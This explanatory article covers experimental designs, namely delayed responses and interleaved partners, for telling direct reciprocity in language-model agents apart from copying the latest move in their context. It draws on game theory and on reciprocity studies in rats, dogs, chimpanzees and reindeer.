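# Delayed and interleaved-partner tests of whom an AI agent reciprocates

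## Reciprocity, copying and the record an AI agent reads

Reciprocity means answering help with help and harm with harm. Biologists and game theorists use it to explain how unrelated individuals come to cooperate. Researchers now look for it in AI agents, programs that use a language model to read a description of a situation, pick an action, read the outcome and pick again. Experimenters usually conclude that an agent reciprocates if, over a run of choices, it cooperates after its partner cooperates and refuses after its partner refuses.

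A simpler possible explanation for the same choices is *recent-move copying*, in which an agent repeats the latest move in its text, whoever made it. A language model works by continuing text, and the partner's last move is usually also the last move in that text. An agent that copies this way will therefore look like a reciprocator as long as it has one partner and answers at once. *Direct reciprocity* means helping a particular individual because that individual helped you. Explaining why ordinary experiments don't separate the two requires a little game theory and a clear account of what an agent has in place of memory.

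### The donation game and the prisoner's dilemma

The simplest game for studying reciprocity is the donation game. In each round a player either cooperates, giving up c points so that the partner gains b points, or defects and gives nothing. The benefit b is larger than c. If c = 1 and b = 3, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 0. If only one player cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the defector gains 3. Whatever the partner does, a player earns 1 point more by defecting, so two selfish players who meet once will both defect, although each would earn 2 points if both cooperated.

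Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, treat the donation game as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. The general game requires only that a player earn the most for defecting against a cooperator, then for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and the least for cooperating with a defector. A common choice of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0, which both *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) and *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) use. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, start from double those values: 10, 6, 2 and 0. These payoffs do not quite make a donation game. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) but only 1 against a defector (1 instead of 0), whereas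 in the donation game the gain is always c.

Repetition changes what a selfish player should do, because a player who defects today can lose help tomorrow. This threat works best when nobody knows which round is last, since defection in a known last round can't be punished later. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) therefore gives a 99% chance of another round after each one. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* instead counts down the remaining rounds, which gives the agent a reason to defect near the end regardless of how its partner has behaved.

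### Strategies as two numbers

A player could in principle consult the whole history of a game before each move. Much of the theory makes do with far less. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1989 to study *reactive strategies*, which depend only on the partner's previous move. Two probabilities describe such a strategy: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. (A third number covers the first round, when there is nothing to react to.)

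| Strategy | p | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, with b = 3 and c = 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The last column gives the degree of reciprocity, r, a term from *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026). It measures how much the player's move depends on the partner's last move. Always-cooperate and always-defect both score zero, so a high rate of cooperation is not evidence of reciprocity.

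Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation. Generous tit-for-tat breaks the chain by sometimes forgiving, and Schmid and colleagues give the amount of forgiveness as q = 1 − c/b. Wolfe and Plotkin's argument about incentives explains this value. If a player slightly raises its long-run rate of cooperation, each extra act costs c and raises the partner's cooperation by r, the partner's degree of reciprocity, which returns a benefit of b × r. Cooperating more therefore benefits the player only if r is greater than c/b. For generous tit-for-tat, r is 1 − (1 − c/b), which equals c/b. If the strategy forgave any more, a selfish partner would do better by defecting.

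Reactive strategies do not depend on the player's own previous move. Schmid and colleagues also study memory-one strategies, which have four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. Describing an agent with *persistence*, a tendency to repeat its own previous move, requires a memory-one strategy.

### What the agent has for memory

A human player can remember earlier rounds, but a language-model agent mostly has to reread them. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts the memory of language models into three kinds: knowledge stored in the parameters during training, the context window, and external storage. The parameters can hold general knowledge about the prisoner's dilemma, but they hold nothing about what a particular partner did in round 3 unless somebody retrains the model during the game.

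That leaves the context window, which Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. Each new turn's input contains the earlier conversation plus the latest message. Anthropic likens the window to working memory. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) qualifies the comparison, describing the standard window as a passive, read-only buffer because the model can take in the contents but lacks human working memory's explicit means of selecting or updating them.

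External storage can hold information that doesn't fit in the context window, but the model can use that information only once it is loaded into the window. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, the model can ask to create, read or change files. The developer's application carries out the request and returns the text, which is added to the context. Without such storage, nothing survives the end of a session. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that each new session starts with no memory of earlier ones.

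Whoever writes the prompt knows exactly which past rounds the agent could have used, whereas an experimenter can't inspect what a rat remembers of yesterday. The *record* is the text of past rounds that the agent gets when it decides, and researchers cut it to different lengths. Huynh and colleagues supply every earlier move and payoff. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the games last thirty rounds and the agent gets only the ten most recent. *The Memory Curse* makes the number of rounds a setting in the prompt. The model may not use everything in the record. *AI Meets Brain* notes that models tend to attend to the beginning and end of the context window and neglect the middle, which already favours the last move.

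### Five rounds that settle nothing

Two hypothetical agents each play a donation game in which the partner moves first in each round and the agent answers at once. The partner is *scripted*, meaning that the experimenter has fixed its moves in advance and the agent can't change them. One agent responds to this partner by playing tit-for-tat. The other has no notion of partners and copies the latest move in the record. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

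| Round | Partner's move | Latest move in the record when the agent decides | Reciprocator | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | D | D | D |
| 3 | D | D | D | D |
| 4 | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | C | C | C | C |

Both agents cooperate after all three of the partner's cooperations and after neither of its defections, so each has estimates of p = 1 and q = 0 and a degree of reciprocity of 1, the maximum. Both also earn 6 points with b = 3 and c = 1. Running five hundred rounds would not distinguish them, because the second and third columns would still be identical and the two rules would still take the same input. Adding noise doesn't distinguish them either, because a copier that slips one time in ten has p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and so does a tit-for-tat player that slips equally often.

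*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, like most of the literature, defines tit-for-tat as cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous action. With only one opponent, "the opponent's previous action" identifies both an individual and a position in the text, so no amount of data from that game can show which of the two the agent is using.

(Many experiments have both players move simultaneously. There the last round in the record contains the agent's own move too, and what counts as the latest move depends on which player each line lists second. A copier might then be repeating itself.)

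Some language models have done something like copying. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether six small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, would repeat a faulty call to a software tool. He put the failed call and its error message into the context and measured how likely the model was to write the same call again. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The presence of the call in the text accounted for 83% of the effect, and the information that it had failed made little difference.

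Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people and two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose a hundred times between two options with unknown payoffs. After each choice they saw both payoffs. A rule that considers only the previous round, and picks whichever option did better in it, matched 67% of the people's choices. It matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and how it received the history. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) documents a different bias, toward the action that occurs most often in the context, even when that action yields a low reward. Further training by reinforcement learning weakened this bias but did not remove it.

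These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none of the three studies included a partner to reciprocate. Gumaan's result concerns an agent's own earlier action, which is closer to persistence than to copying somebody else. Experimenters therefore have to rule out recent-move copying as a rival explanation, but the evidence does not show that current agents play games this way.

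Two changes to the experiment can distinguish reciprocity from copying the latest move. The first is a *lag* of several rounds between the partner's act and the agent's first chance to respond, so that something else comes last in the record. The second is to mix several partners in one record, so that the agent decides how to treat one partner when the latest move is another's.

### Repaying a helper and passing help on

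With more than one partner, an agent could also show *generalized reciprocity*, which means helping anyone because someone, no matter who, helped it. Suppose a colleague covers your shift. Covering hers next month because she covered yours is direct reciprocity, while covering for whoever asks next because somebody covered for you is generalized reciprocity.

The best-known animal evidence comes from Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*. Their rats had learned to pull a stick that delivered food to a neighbour but not to themselves. Over five days, 19 rats received food from three unfamiliar partners, and at another time the same rats sat with three partners that did not pull. Each rat then met a new partner, and the rats pulled 21% more often for this stranger if they had recently been helped. Rutte and Taborsky also describe a follow-up in which a rat was about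 51% more likely to help a partner that had helped her before than to help a stranger after anonymous help. Rats therefore show both direct and generalized reciprocity. Rutte and Taborsky warn that some of the published evidence for direct reciprocity may really show the generalized kind, because few studies had included controls that would distinguish the two, and this concern applies well beyond rats.

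Generalized reciprocity is hard to distinguish from recent-move copying. Rutte and Taborsky point out that it requires an animal to remember only its own last experience with any partner. An agent that cooperates with B right after A cooperated might be passing on A's help or repeating A's move. A copier repeats the latest move even when that move gave it no help, for example when one stranger made it toward another, so such moves can separate the two explanations. A delay may also separate them. One of Rutte and Taborsky's arguments against imitation in their rats is that about 24 hours passed between watching a partner pull and having the chance to pull.

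### When the wrong party gets the reward

Agents already deal with several parties. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for employees in the company's San Francisco office, Claude agents advertised, haggled and closed 186 deals for real goods on the employees' behalf. An agent in that position has a history with each counterpart, and it matters which history it acts on.

The format of the text makes this difficult. The interfaces available for the experiments in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) had no separate roles for different users, so the researchers entered everyone's messages as one user's and labelled who had written what. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) collects cases in which assistants among several people credited information to the wrong participant or merged several participants' beliefs into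 one. An agent that made similar mistakes about who did what, rather than who said what, would reward and punish the wrong players. The probability that a player treats its current partner as it would have treated the previous one is called the *crosstalk rate*.

A purchasing agent might deal with two suppliers in turn. Supplier A delivers late, and the agent then withholds an early payment from supplier B. This is unfair to B, but the effect on A's incentives is arguably worse. By Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, A benefits from cooperating only if the agent's response to A's own conduct is stronger than c/b. If the agent always responds to whoever moved last, which is always B when A's turn comes, its response to A's conduct is zero, so a selfish A does best by always delivering late.

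## Delaying the chance to respond

Adding a lag is the simpler of the two changes because it needs only one scripted partner, A. For a lag of d rounds, the experimenter tosses a coin in round t − d to decide whether A helps the agent or refuses. The next d − 1 rounds are *filler rounds*, in which the record shows one stranger helping or refusing to help another, while A does nothing and the agent has no move. In round t the agent meets A again and chooses whether to cooperate. The experimenter repeats this sequence many times, clearing the record and tossing the coin again each time.

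These trials give one number for each lag:

R(d) = P(agent cooperates | A was kind in round t − d) − P(agent cooperates | A was unkind in round t − d)

With d = 1 there is no filler, and R(1) is p − q, the degree of reciprocity. For larger d, R(d) measures the same dependence across a gap.

The filler moves must be balanced so that the last one is cooperative equally often after A's kind and unkind acts. Suppose instead that the last filler move matches A's act in 15 of 20 trials of each type. An agent that copies the latest move then cooperates in 15 of 20 trials after kind acts and 5 of 20 after unkind ones. Its R(d) is 0.5, even though A's act had no influence on the agent's choices.

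### A worked example with a lag of four

With d = 4, A acts in round 1, strangers fill rounds 2 to 4, and the agent decides in round 5. A's act and the last filler move can combine in four ways. The table shows how many times each of three hypothetical agents cooperates in ten trials of each combination. The forgetful reciprocator remembers A's act 70% of the time and otherwise copies the last filler move.

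| A's act (round 1) | Last filler move (round 4) | Copier | Reciprocator | Forgetful reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | D | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| D | C | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| D | D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **R(4)** | | **0** | **1** | **0.7** |

The copier cooperates in half the trials whatever A did, so its score is zero. The forgetful agent cooperates in 17 of 20 trials after kindness and 3 of 20 after unkindness, and the difference, 0.7, equals its chance of remembering.

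This holds more generally. Let m(d) be the chance that a tit-for-tat player remembers an act from d rounds ago, and let g be its chance of cooperating when it doesn't remember. It then cooperates with probability m(d) + (1 − m(d))g after a kind act and (1 − m(d))g after an unkind one. Subtracting the second from the first gives R(d) = m(d). Balanced filler keeps g the same in both cases, even for an agent that guesses by copying.

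A copier scores 1 at lag d = 1 and 0 at every longer lag. A reciprocator with perfect memory has the same score at every lag, while one with fading memory scores lower as the lag grows. The constant score can be below 1. For example, a generous tit-for-tat player with p − q = 1/3 scores 1/3 at every lag. An agent that copies on 40% of its decisions and reciprocates on the rest scores 1 without filler and 0.6 with any amount of filler. Testing a single lag would not distinguish this agent from a forgetful one, so several lags are worth testing.

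Even if the line is perfectly flat, the test needs a second partner to distinguish direct from generalized reciprocity. In the example, only A has helped the agent, so an agent that helps anyone after receiving help would treat A just as a direct reciprocator does.

### Copying that survives the gap

A copier can still score above zero if A keeps moving during the gap. This happens when a researcher takes the lag from an ordinary repeated game, comparing the agent's choice in round t with A's move in round t − d even though A also moved in the rounds between. Suppose A repeats its previous move 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time. The correlation between consecutive moves is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A copier repeats A's move from round t − 1, which comes d − 1 rounds after the move being tested, so R(d) = 0.8^(d − 1). This gives 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 at lags of 2, 3 and 4, and a reciprocator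 with a fading memory would produce the same kind of curve. Researchers can prevent this by keeping A from moving during the gap or, if A has to move, by tossing a separate fair coin for each of its moves, which brings the correlation to zero.

The agent's own moves can cause the same trouble if it keeps playing during the gap, perhaps against a stranger. If A cooperates in round 1, the agent cooperates with the stranger in round 2, because it copies the latest move, which is still A's. It then repeats its own move every round, so it cooperates with A in round 5. If A had defected in round 1, the agent would have defected in round 5. R(4) is therefore 1, even though the agent copied A only once and then just repeated itself. If it repeats itself only 90% of the time, R(4) is 0.51, the same as with the correlated partner.

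The experimenter can break this chain by having the agent only watch during the gap, as in the basic design. If the agent has to act, the experimenter can choose its filler moves by coin toss and enter them in the record as the agent's own. An agent that repeats its last move will then be repeating a random one. Balancing the stranger's moves is not enough, because an agent that repeats its own moves ignores the stranger's.

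### For a language model, a delay is text

During a four-day delay, a rat or a person experiences both elapsed time and intervening events, but a language model is affected only by the text it receives. If the experimenter sends the same record today and again next week, the model receives the same input both times, so the delay causes no forgetting. A line saying that three weeks have passed may change the agent's choice, but only because the model reads it.

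Experimenters should report a lag in both rounds and words, because three filler rounds can take up thirty words or three thousand. The filler must also contain moves to rule out copying. A long passage about the weather separates A's act from the decision, but it contains no cooperation or defection, so A's act is still the latest move in the record, and an agent that copies the latest move will repeat it. Comparing filler that contains moves with neutral text of equal length can show whether distance alone weakens the response or whether the competing moves do.

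The act must also still be in the record the agent sees. If the agent sees only the ten most recent rounds, R(d) is zero at a lag of eleven for any agent.

### Late chances and late news

In the lag design, the agent reads about A's act at once but can respond only later. This is easy to confuse with delaying the information, as when A defects in round 1 but the record reports it only in round 4. Delaying the information defeats the purpose of the test because the report becomes the latest move in the text. Both a copier repeating that move and a reciprocator responding to it in kind then score 1.

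According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, among many other outcomes, in a repeated game. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extended this result to players who learn of each other's moves after random delays. In one of its models, a report of a past move is almost perfectly accurate but may never arrive. In the other, all players receive the same imperfect signals late and can exchange free messages after each round. For both models, the paper constructs strategies in which players wait to respond until all the relevant signals have very probably arrived. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) uses a version of this method for delays with a known maximum, taking a strategy designed for instant information and postponing every response by that maximum.

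A player of this kind chooses its own lag before reciprocating. It would score zero at short lags and well above zero at the lag it chose, so an experimenter who tested only d = 1 would wrongly conclude that it never reciprocates.

Slow responses weaken a partner's incentive to cooperate, whatever the reason for the delay. The threshold for a selfish partner rises above c/b as the lag grows, because the game may end before the partner is repaid. If each round has probability δ of being followed by another, A has probability δ^d of still being in the game when repayment comes d rounds later. Kindness therefore benefits A only if the agent's response, R(d), is greater than c/(b × δ^d). With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, R(d) has to exceed 0.37 at a lag of one round and 0.51 at a lag of four. With the 99% chance of continuation that *The Memory Curse* used, the threshold rises only from 0.34 to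 0.35 over the same lags.

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) cites similar findings by Friedman and colleagues. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, players could switch moves at any moment, and mutual cooperation increased as reactions became faster. The 2026 paper is, by its own account, the first to analyse delays with language-model agents. However, it covers communication delays, which are closer to receiving news late than to getting a late chance to respond.

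Taking turns is something else again. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, model two players who act alternately, as animals do when they groom each other. Each player's choice depends on the co-player's action one period ago and its own action two periods ago. Let p_CD be the chance of cooperating after one's own cooperation and the co-player's defection, and so on for the other combinations. In an unchanging environment, Sun and colleagues give these conditions for a strategy that cooperates fully with itself and that no selfish player can profit by abandoning:

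p_CC = 1, p_CD ≤ 1 − (c/(b − c)) × p_DD, and p_CD ≤ 1 − (c/b) × p_DC

A reactive strategy does not depend on the player's own earlier action, so p_DC = p_CC = 1 and p_CD = p_DD = q. Both inequalities then reduce to q ≤ 1 − c/b, the limit on forgiveness that defines generous tit-for-tat, so alternation does not change that limit.

Alternating moves make mistakes more damaging for strict tit-for-tat. In simultaneous play, the retaliation after one mistake turns half of all later moves into defections. When the players alternate, each copies the defection just before its own move, so every later move is a defection until someone makes another mistake.

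Alternation does not help to determine whether the agent is copying, because the co-player's act still comes immediately before the response in the record.

### The last act or a running tally

Real partners usually have a history of more than one act, and after a delay an agent might remember either the most recent act or some total. A test can distinguish these by having partner A help nine times and then refuse once before the delay. An agent that goes by the last act will refuse to help A, while one that keeps a tally will probably still help.

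R(d) can be small even when an agent responds strongly to a tally of its partner's acts. For example, an agent might cooperate with a probability equal to the share of kind acts among A's last ten. Changing any single act moves that probability by 0.1, so R(d) is 0.1, and an experimenter might dismiss the agent as unresponsive. But if the experimenter holds the last act fixed and varies the total from two kind acts to eight, the probability of cooperation rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

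Animals might keep such a tally without counting. Berra (2014), in *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity*, argues for Schino and Aureli's idea of "emotional bookkeeping", in which good experiences with a partner leave an emotional trace that is enough to motivate help later. Her evidence is that reciprocity in primates often shows up over months but not over minutes. Japanese macaques, for instance, prefer to groom and support the individuals that have groomed and supported them most overall. Yet in a year of observation, related macaques never supported each other immediately after grooming. If Berra is right, experiments with short lags and single acts are poorly suited to detecting this kind of reciprocity. Rats seem to work differently. According to *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, they do not combine successive experiences with a partner,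 and they may save memory by replacing old information with new.

A language model carries no emotional trace from one session to the next, so it has to work out a tally from the record or read one it wrote earlier. An agent that noted "A is reliable" after round 1 and keeps that note at the end of its record has effectively shortened the lag, because the information it needs is right next to the decision.

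An agent may also favour whichever action is most frequent in the text, regardless of who took it, a bias that *LLMs are Greedy Agents* documented. With d = 4, the record holds A's act and three filler moves. Suppose the agent follows the majority of the four and tosses a coin when they tie. If the filler moves are random coin tosses, the agent cooperates 69% of the time after A's kindness and 31% of the time after A's unkindness, because A's act counts towards the majority. R(4) is then about 0.38 without any reciprocity.

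The experimenter can compensate for this by choosing filler that gives every record two cooperations and two defections. After a kind act, the filler is one cooperation and two defections, and after an unkind act, it is two cooperations and one defection. The experimenter can still order the filler so that half the trials of each type end in a cooperation.

### What happened when animals had to wait

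Even a brief pause greatly weakens the match between how long one chimpanzee grooms another and how long it is groomed in return. In *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay*, Phelps, Ng and colleagues (2018) analysed 44 hours of observations of 26 chimpanzees at Chester Zoo, comparing the length of each spell of grooming with that of the spell in which the roles were reversed. In 555 pairs the two spells overlapped, and each extra minute of grooming went with about 40 more seconds in return. In the other 277 pairs the return came after a pause of up to 4 hours and 26 minutes, and each extra minute went with about 3 more seconds, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

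This closely resembles a copier's curve, which is high with no gap and zero after one. Phelps and colleagues suggest that matching during a shared bout requires only that each animal monitor what the other is doing now. But the chimpanzees still groomed back after a pause, and only the match in duration disappeared. The data also can't be used to calculate R(d), because they include only pairs in which grooming was returned and so contain no rate of grooming for partners that had given none. Activity during the gap was also uncontrolled, so a chimpanzee might have given its groomer food in return, which the observer did not count.

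Balanced grooming totals are weak evidence that animals keep track of what they give and receive. Earlier work on wild chimpanzees had found that grooming within pairs became more evenly balanced over longer periods, up to 22 months, but Phelps and colleagues point out that totals can even out by chance when there are enough bouts. In the same study, they replaced the real durations with random draws from each animal's own record. The delayed grooming was no better matched than these random draws, whether they summed it over 20 minutes or four hours.

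Reindeer mothers sometimes nurse each other's calves. In *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity ...*, Engelhardt, Weladji and colleagues (2023) report much longer delays before mothers return the favour. In a group of 25 mothers observed on 65 days in 2012, each nursing that a mother's calf received from another mother was associated with about 5% more nursings in return. Two groups of eight, observed on 25 days in 2013, showed no such effect. Mothers took an average of 19.4 days to repay the particular mother who had helped them, so Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that many repayments in 2013 could have come after the observations ended.

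For generalized reciprocity they report an average delay of only 1.1 days, and they had predicted a shorter delay because the effect of anonymous help should wear off sooner. The comparison is weak evidence for this. They could not tell which rule a given nursing followed, so they timed the same events under both: how long until the mother nursed the helper's calf, and how long until she nursed any calf but her own. The wait for any calf can never be longer than the wait for the helper's calf. In a group of 25, a mother who chose among the other calves at random would take roughly 24 times as long to nurse a particular calf as to nurse any of them. The observed ratio was about 17, and latencies like these would arise without reciprocity of either kind.

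Only the dog experiments controlled who helped whom. In *Dogs fail to reciprocate the receipt of food from a human*, McGetrick, Poncet and colleagues (2021) had 21 pet dogs meet two strangers on separate days. The helpful stranger pressed a button that released food for the dog, while the unhelpful one pressed an identical button that did nothing, to control for dogs simply imitating the pressing. Later the dogs could press their own button to give the human chocolates or nuts, and they pressed it about equally for both strangers. They also pressed it no more when the human could eat the food than when the human couldn't reach it or was absent.

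The dogs were tested 1 to 22 days after they last met either stranger, 8.5 days on average. Taken alone, this null result could mean that the dogs had forgotten who fed them, or that they remembered and did not care. McGetrick and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, again with 21 dogs, in which the test came about two minutes after the experience. The dogs still did not reciprocate, so the long delay cannot fully explain the first result. They did not approach the helpful human sooner or stay nearby longer in either experiment, which suggests that they may never have registered who was responsible for the food.

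The second experiment changed more than the delay. The dogs had 20 trials with each stranger instead of 50, and the unhelpful human no longer pressed anything, so if the dogs had favoured the helper, imitation could have explained it. A cleaner comparison would vary only the delay. It would also begin with a condition in which the subject responds without a delay, because a score of zero after a long delay is evidence of forgetting only if the score after a short delay was higher.

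## Interleaving several partners in one record

A lag can rule out copying of the partner's most recent move, but with a single partner it can't distinguish direct from generalized reciprocity. Ordinary two-player scores can't rule out either copying or generalized reciprocity. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. Its degree of reciprocity was therefore 0.88, but that score doesn't show whether it was responding to that partner in particular.

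Testing with a single partner can mislead researchers, as a study of dogs shows. Gfrerer and Taborsky (2017), in *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity*, trained Swiss army dogs to pull a rope that moved food to a dog in the next kennel. In their first experiment, 11 dogs pulled more often for a partner that had fed them than for one that had not. Researchers could have taken this result alone as evidence of direct reciprocity, but the dogs also pulled more often for a stranger after other dogs had fed them. Gfrerer and Taborsky then had ten new dogs pull for a known helper and for a stranger, and found no significant difference. Ten dogs are too few to rule out a small preference for the helper, but generalized reciprocity is enough to explain the results.

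Putting several partners in one record addresses both problems. The agent has a history with each partner, and after one partner acts, others act before the agent has a chance to respond to the first.

### Building the schedule

The experimenter creates at least three scripted partners and gives each a label, such as a name, that it keeps throughout. In each cycle, every partner meets the agent once and either helps it or refuses, as decided by a separate fair coin toss. The order of the partners is randomized again each cycle. After one or more cycles, the agent learns which partner it now faces and chooses whether to cooperate.

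The tosses have to be independent. If Ana and Ben tended to help at the same time, an agent that responded only to Ben would seem to respond to Ana. The order has to vary too. If Ana always acted first, an agent that repeated the first move in the record would seem to respond to her. If each partner acts only once, two partners are too few, because there is no majority when they disagree and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the agent follows the majority. The partners act towards the agent itself, unlike the strangers in the lag design, who helped or refused each other, so an agent inclined towards generalized reciprocity has some help to pass on.

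The experimenter then sorts the decisions into two types. In an *agreement trial*, the current partner's last move matches someone else's latest move, so a direct reciprocator and a copier make the same choice. In a *conflict trial*, the two moves differ. Fair coin tosses make about half of all decisions conflict trials, and only these can separate the two rules. Agreement trials can be used to check whether the agent responds to past moves at all. An agent that cooperates half the time whether everyone has helped or everyone has refused may not have understood the game.

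A conflict trial separates the rules only if someone else acted after the current partner. Suppose Ben defects, Cleo cooperates and the agent now faces Cleo. Her move differs from Ben's, so this is a conflict trial, but her move is also the latest in the record. An agent that copies the latest move will therefore cooperate, and so will one that reciprocates Cleo's move. The experimenter should analyse such trials separately, as a measure of how the agent responds without a delay.

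An experimenter can send a language model the same record three times, asking each time for a decision about a different partner, and no decision affects the others. In this respect models are easier to test than animals, since a rat that has just faced one partner carries that experience into its next test.

The agent should make only one decision per record. Otherwise it could carry Ana's move forward by repeating itself, as in the lag design.

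### Ana, Ben and Cleo

Suppose Ana cooperates with the agent, Ben defects, Cleo defects, and the agent then decides how to treat Ana. In the reverse case, Ana defects and the other two cooperate. The table gives the choice each rule predicts.

| Rule | Ana C, Ben D, Cleo D | Ana D, Ben C, Cleo C |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | C | D |
| Recent-move copying | D | C |
| Generalized reciprocity, based on the last experience | D | C |
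| Generalized reciprocity, based on any help received | C | C |
| Following the majority | D | C |
| Always cooperating | C | C |

Generalized reciprocity needs two rows because "someone helped me" can refer to the last encounter or to any earlier encounter. An agent that considers only the last encounter refuses Ana in the first sequence, because Cleo has just refused it. An agent that counts help from any earlier encounter cooperates in both sequences, because someone helped it in each.

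Both sequences are needed because an agent may cooperate with Ana in the first one to repay her or because it cooperates with everyone, and may defect against her in the mirror image to punish her or because it defects against everyone. Subtracting the rate of cooperation in the mirror image from the rate in the first sequence removes these general tendencies. The difference is 1 for direct reciprocity, 0 for always cooperating or always defecting, and −1 for copying the latest move. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time regardless of the record would look like a good reciprocator in the first sequence, but its difference is 0.

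In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people's cooperation rate was 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models were highly cooperative in both conditions.

Three rows of the table are identical, so this pair of sequences can't distinguish between copying, following the majority and passing on the last experience. If the experimenter changes Ben's move so that he and Ana cooperate and Cleo defects, an agent that follows the majority cooperates with Ana, while one that copies the latest move defects. Choosing each move by an independent coin toss produces this sequence as often as any other. To separate copying from passing on the last experience, the experimenter can end the record with a move between two strangers.

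Another problem is that Ana comes first in both sequences, so an agent that repeats the first move in the record makes the same choices as a direct reciprocator. Moving her to the middle solves this. If Ben defects, Ana cooperates and Cleo defects, an agent that repeats the first move will defect against Ana, while a direct reciprocator will cooperate.

Even then, Ana's move is the only cooperative one in the record, and an agent might repeat whichever move stands out. The experimenter can check this by showing the agent the same record and asking it to choose a move toward Ben. A direct reciprocator will defect against Ben, while an agent that repeats the unusual move will cooperate with him.

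Many agents will follow a mixture of rules. If an agent repays Ana on 70% of its decisions and copies the latest move on the rest, it cooperates with her 70% of the time in the first sequence and 30% of the time in the mirror image, a difference of 0.4. An agent that repays her on 40% of its decisions and otherwise always cooperates has the same difference, so estimating how often an agent uses each rule requires more kinds of sequence and a statistical model.

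### Rats with four partners

Nina Kettler, Manon Schweinfurth and Michael Taborsky ran a four-partner version of this test in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*. They trained 49 female rats on a stick-pulling task like Rutte and Taborsky's. The 12 that pulled most often in training became cooperators, the 13 that pulled least often became defectors, and the other 24 were the focal rats, whose choices the experiment measured.

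On each of four consecutive days, the focal rat spent seven minutes beside a different unfamiliar partner. In the sequence CCCD, the first three partners fed the focal rat and the fourth did not. In DDDC, only the fourth did. The researchers blocked the defectors' food platform so that they couldn't provide food. On the fifth day, the focal rat had seven minutes in which it could pull food for one of its four earlier partners.

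Every focal rat went through both sequences, 15 days apart, and was tested each time with the partner from the same day of each sequence. A rat tested with its day-two partner therefore faced a cooperator after one sequence and a defector after the other, with the same delay each time. Each day's group had six rats.

On the fifth day, 21 of the 24 rats gave more food to the cooperator than to the defector. They also started pulling sooner for a cooperator, after a median of 7 seconds, compared with 107 seconds for a defector. Kettler and her co-authors then used a single statistical model to estimate three effects on the amount of food given. The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no effect.

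| Influence | Estimate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's role (cooperator or defector) | −1.01 | 0.18 | < 0.001 |
| Last experience (CCCD or DDDC) | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Day of the encounter with the partner | −0.001 | 0.078 | 0.99 |

A defector received an estimated 36% as much food as a cooperator, with the other influences held equal. Neither the last experience nor the day of the encounter had a statistically significant effect. The rats also tended to return more food to cooperators that had given more, with a correlation of 0.49.

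Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2020), in *Rats play tit-for-tat instead of integrating social experience over multiple interactions*, used the same sequences with a single partner, which cooperated on three days and not on the fourth, or did the opposite. These rats based their response on the partner's most recent behaviour. A rat's last encounter therefore seems to influence how it treats its current partner if the encounter was with that partner, and much less, if at all, if it was with another rat.

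### How two influences can cancel out

The two sequences test different things depending on which partner the rat meets on day five. For each of the first three partners, the partner's own move matches the majority and differs from the last move. A rat that copied the last move would therefore favour the defector, while one that followed the majority would favour the cooperator, as a direct reciprocator would. The fourth partner's own move is the last move and differs from the majority, so a rat that copied the last move would favour the cooperator and one that followed the majority would favour the defector.

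The experiment can establish direct reciprocity only with both groups, because neither simple rule favours the cooperator in both. But only six of the 24 rats met their fourth partner again. Without those six, a colony of rats that followed the majority could have produced the main result.

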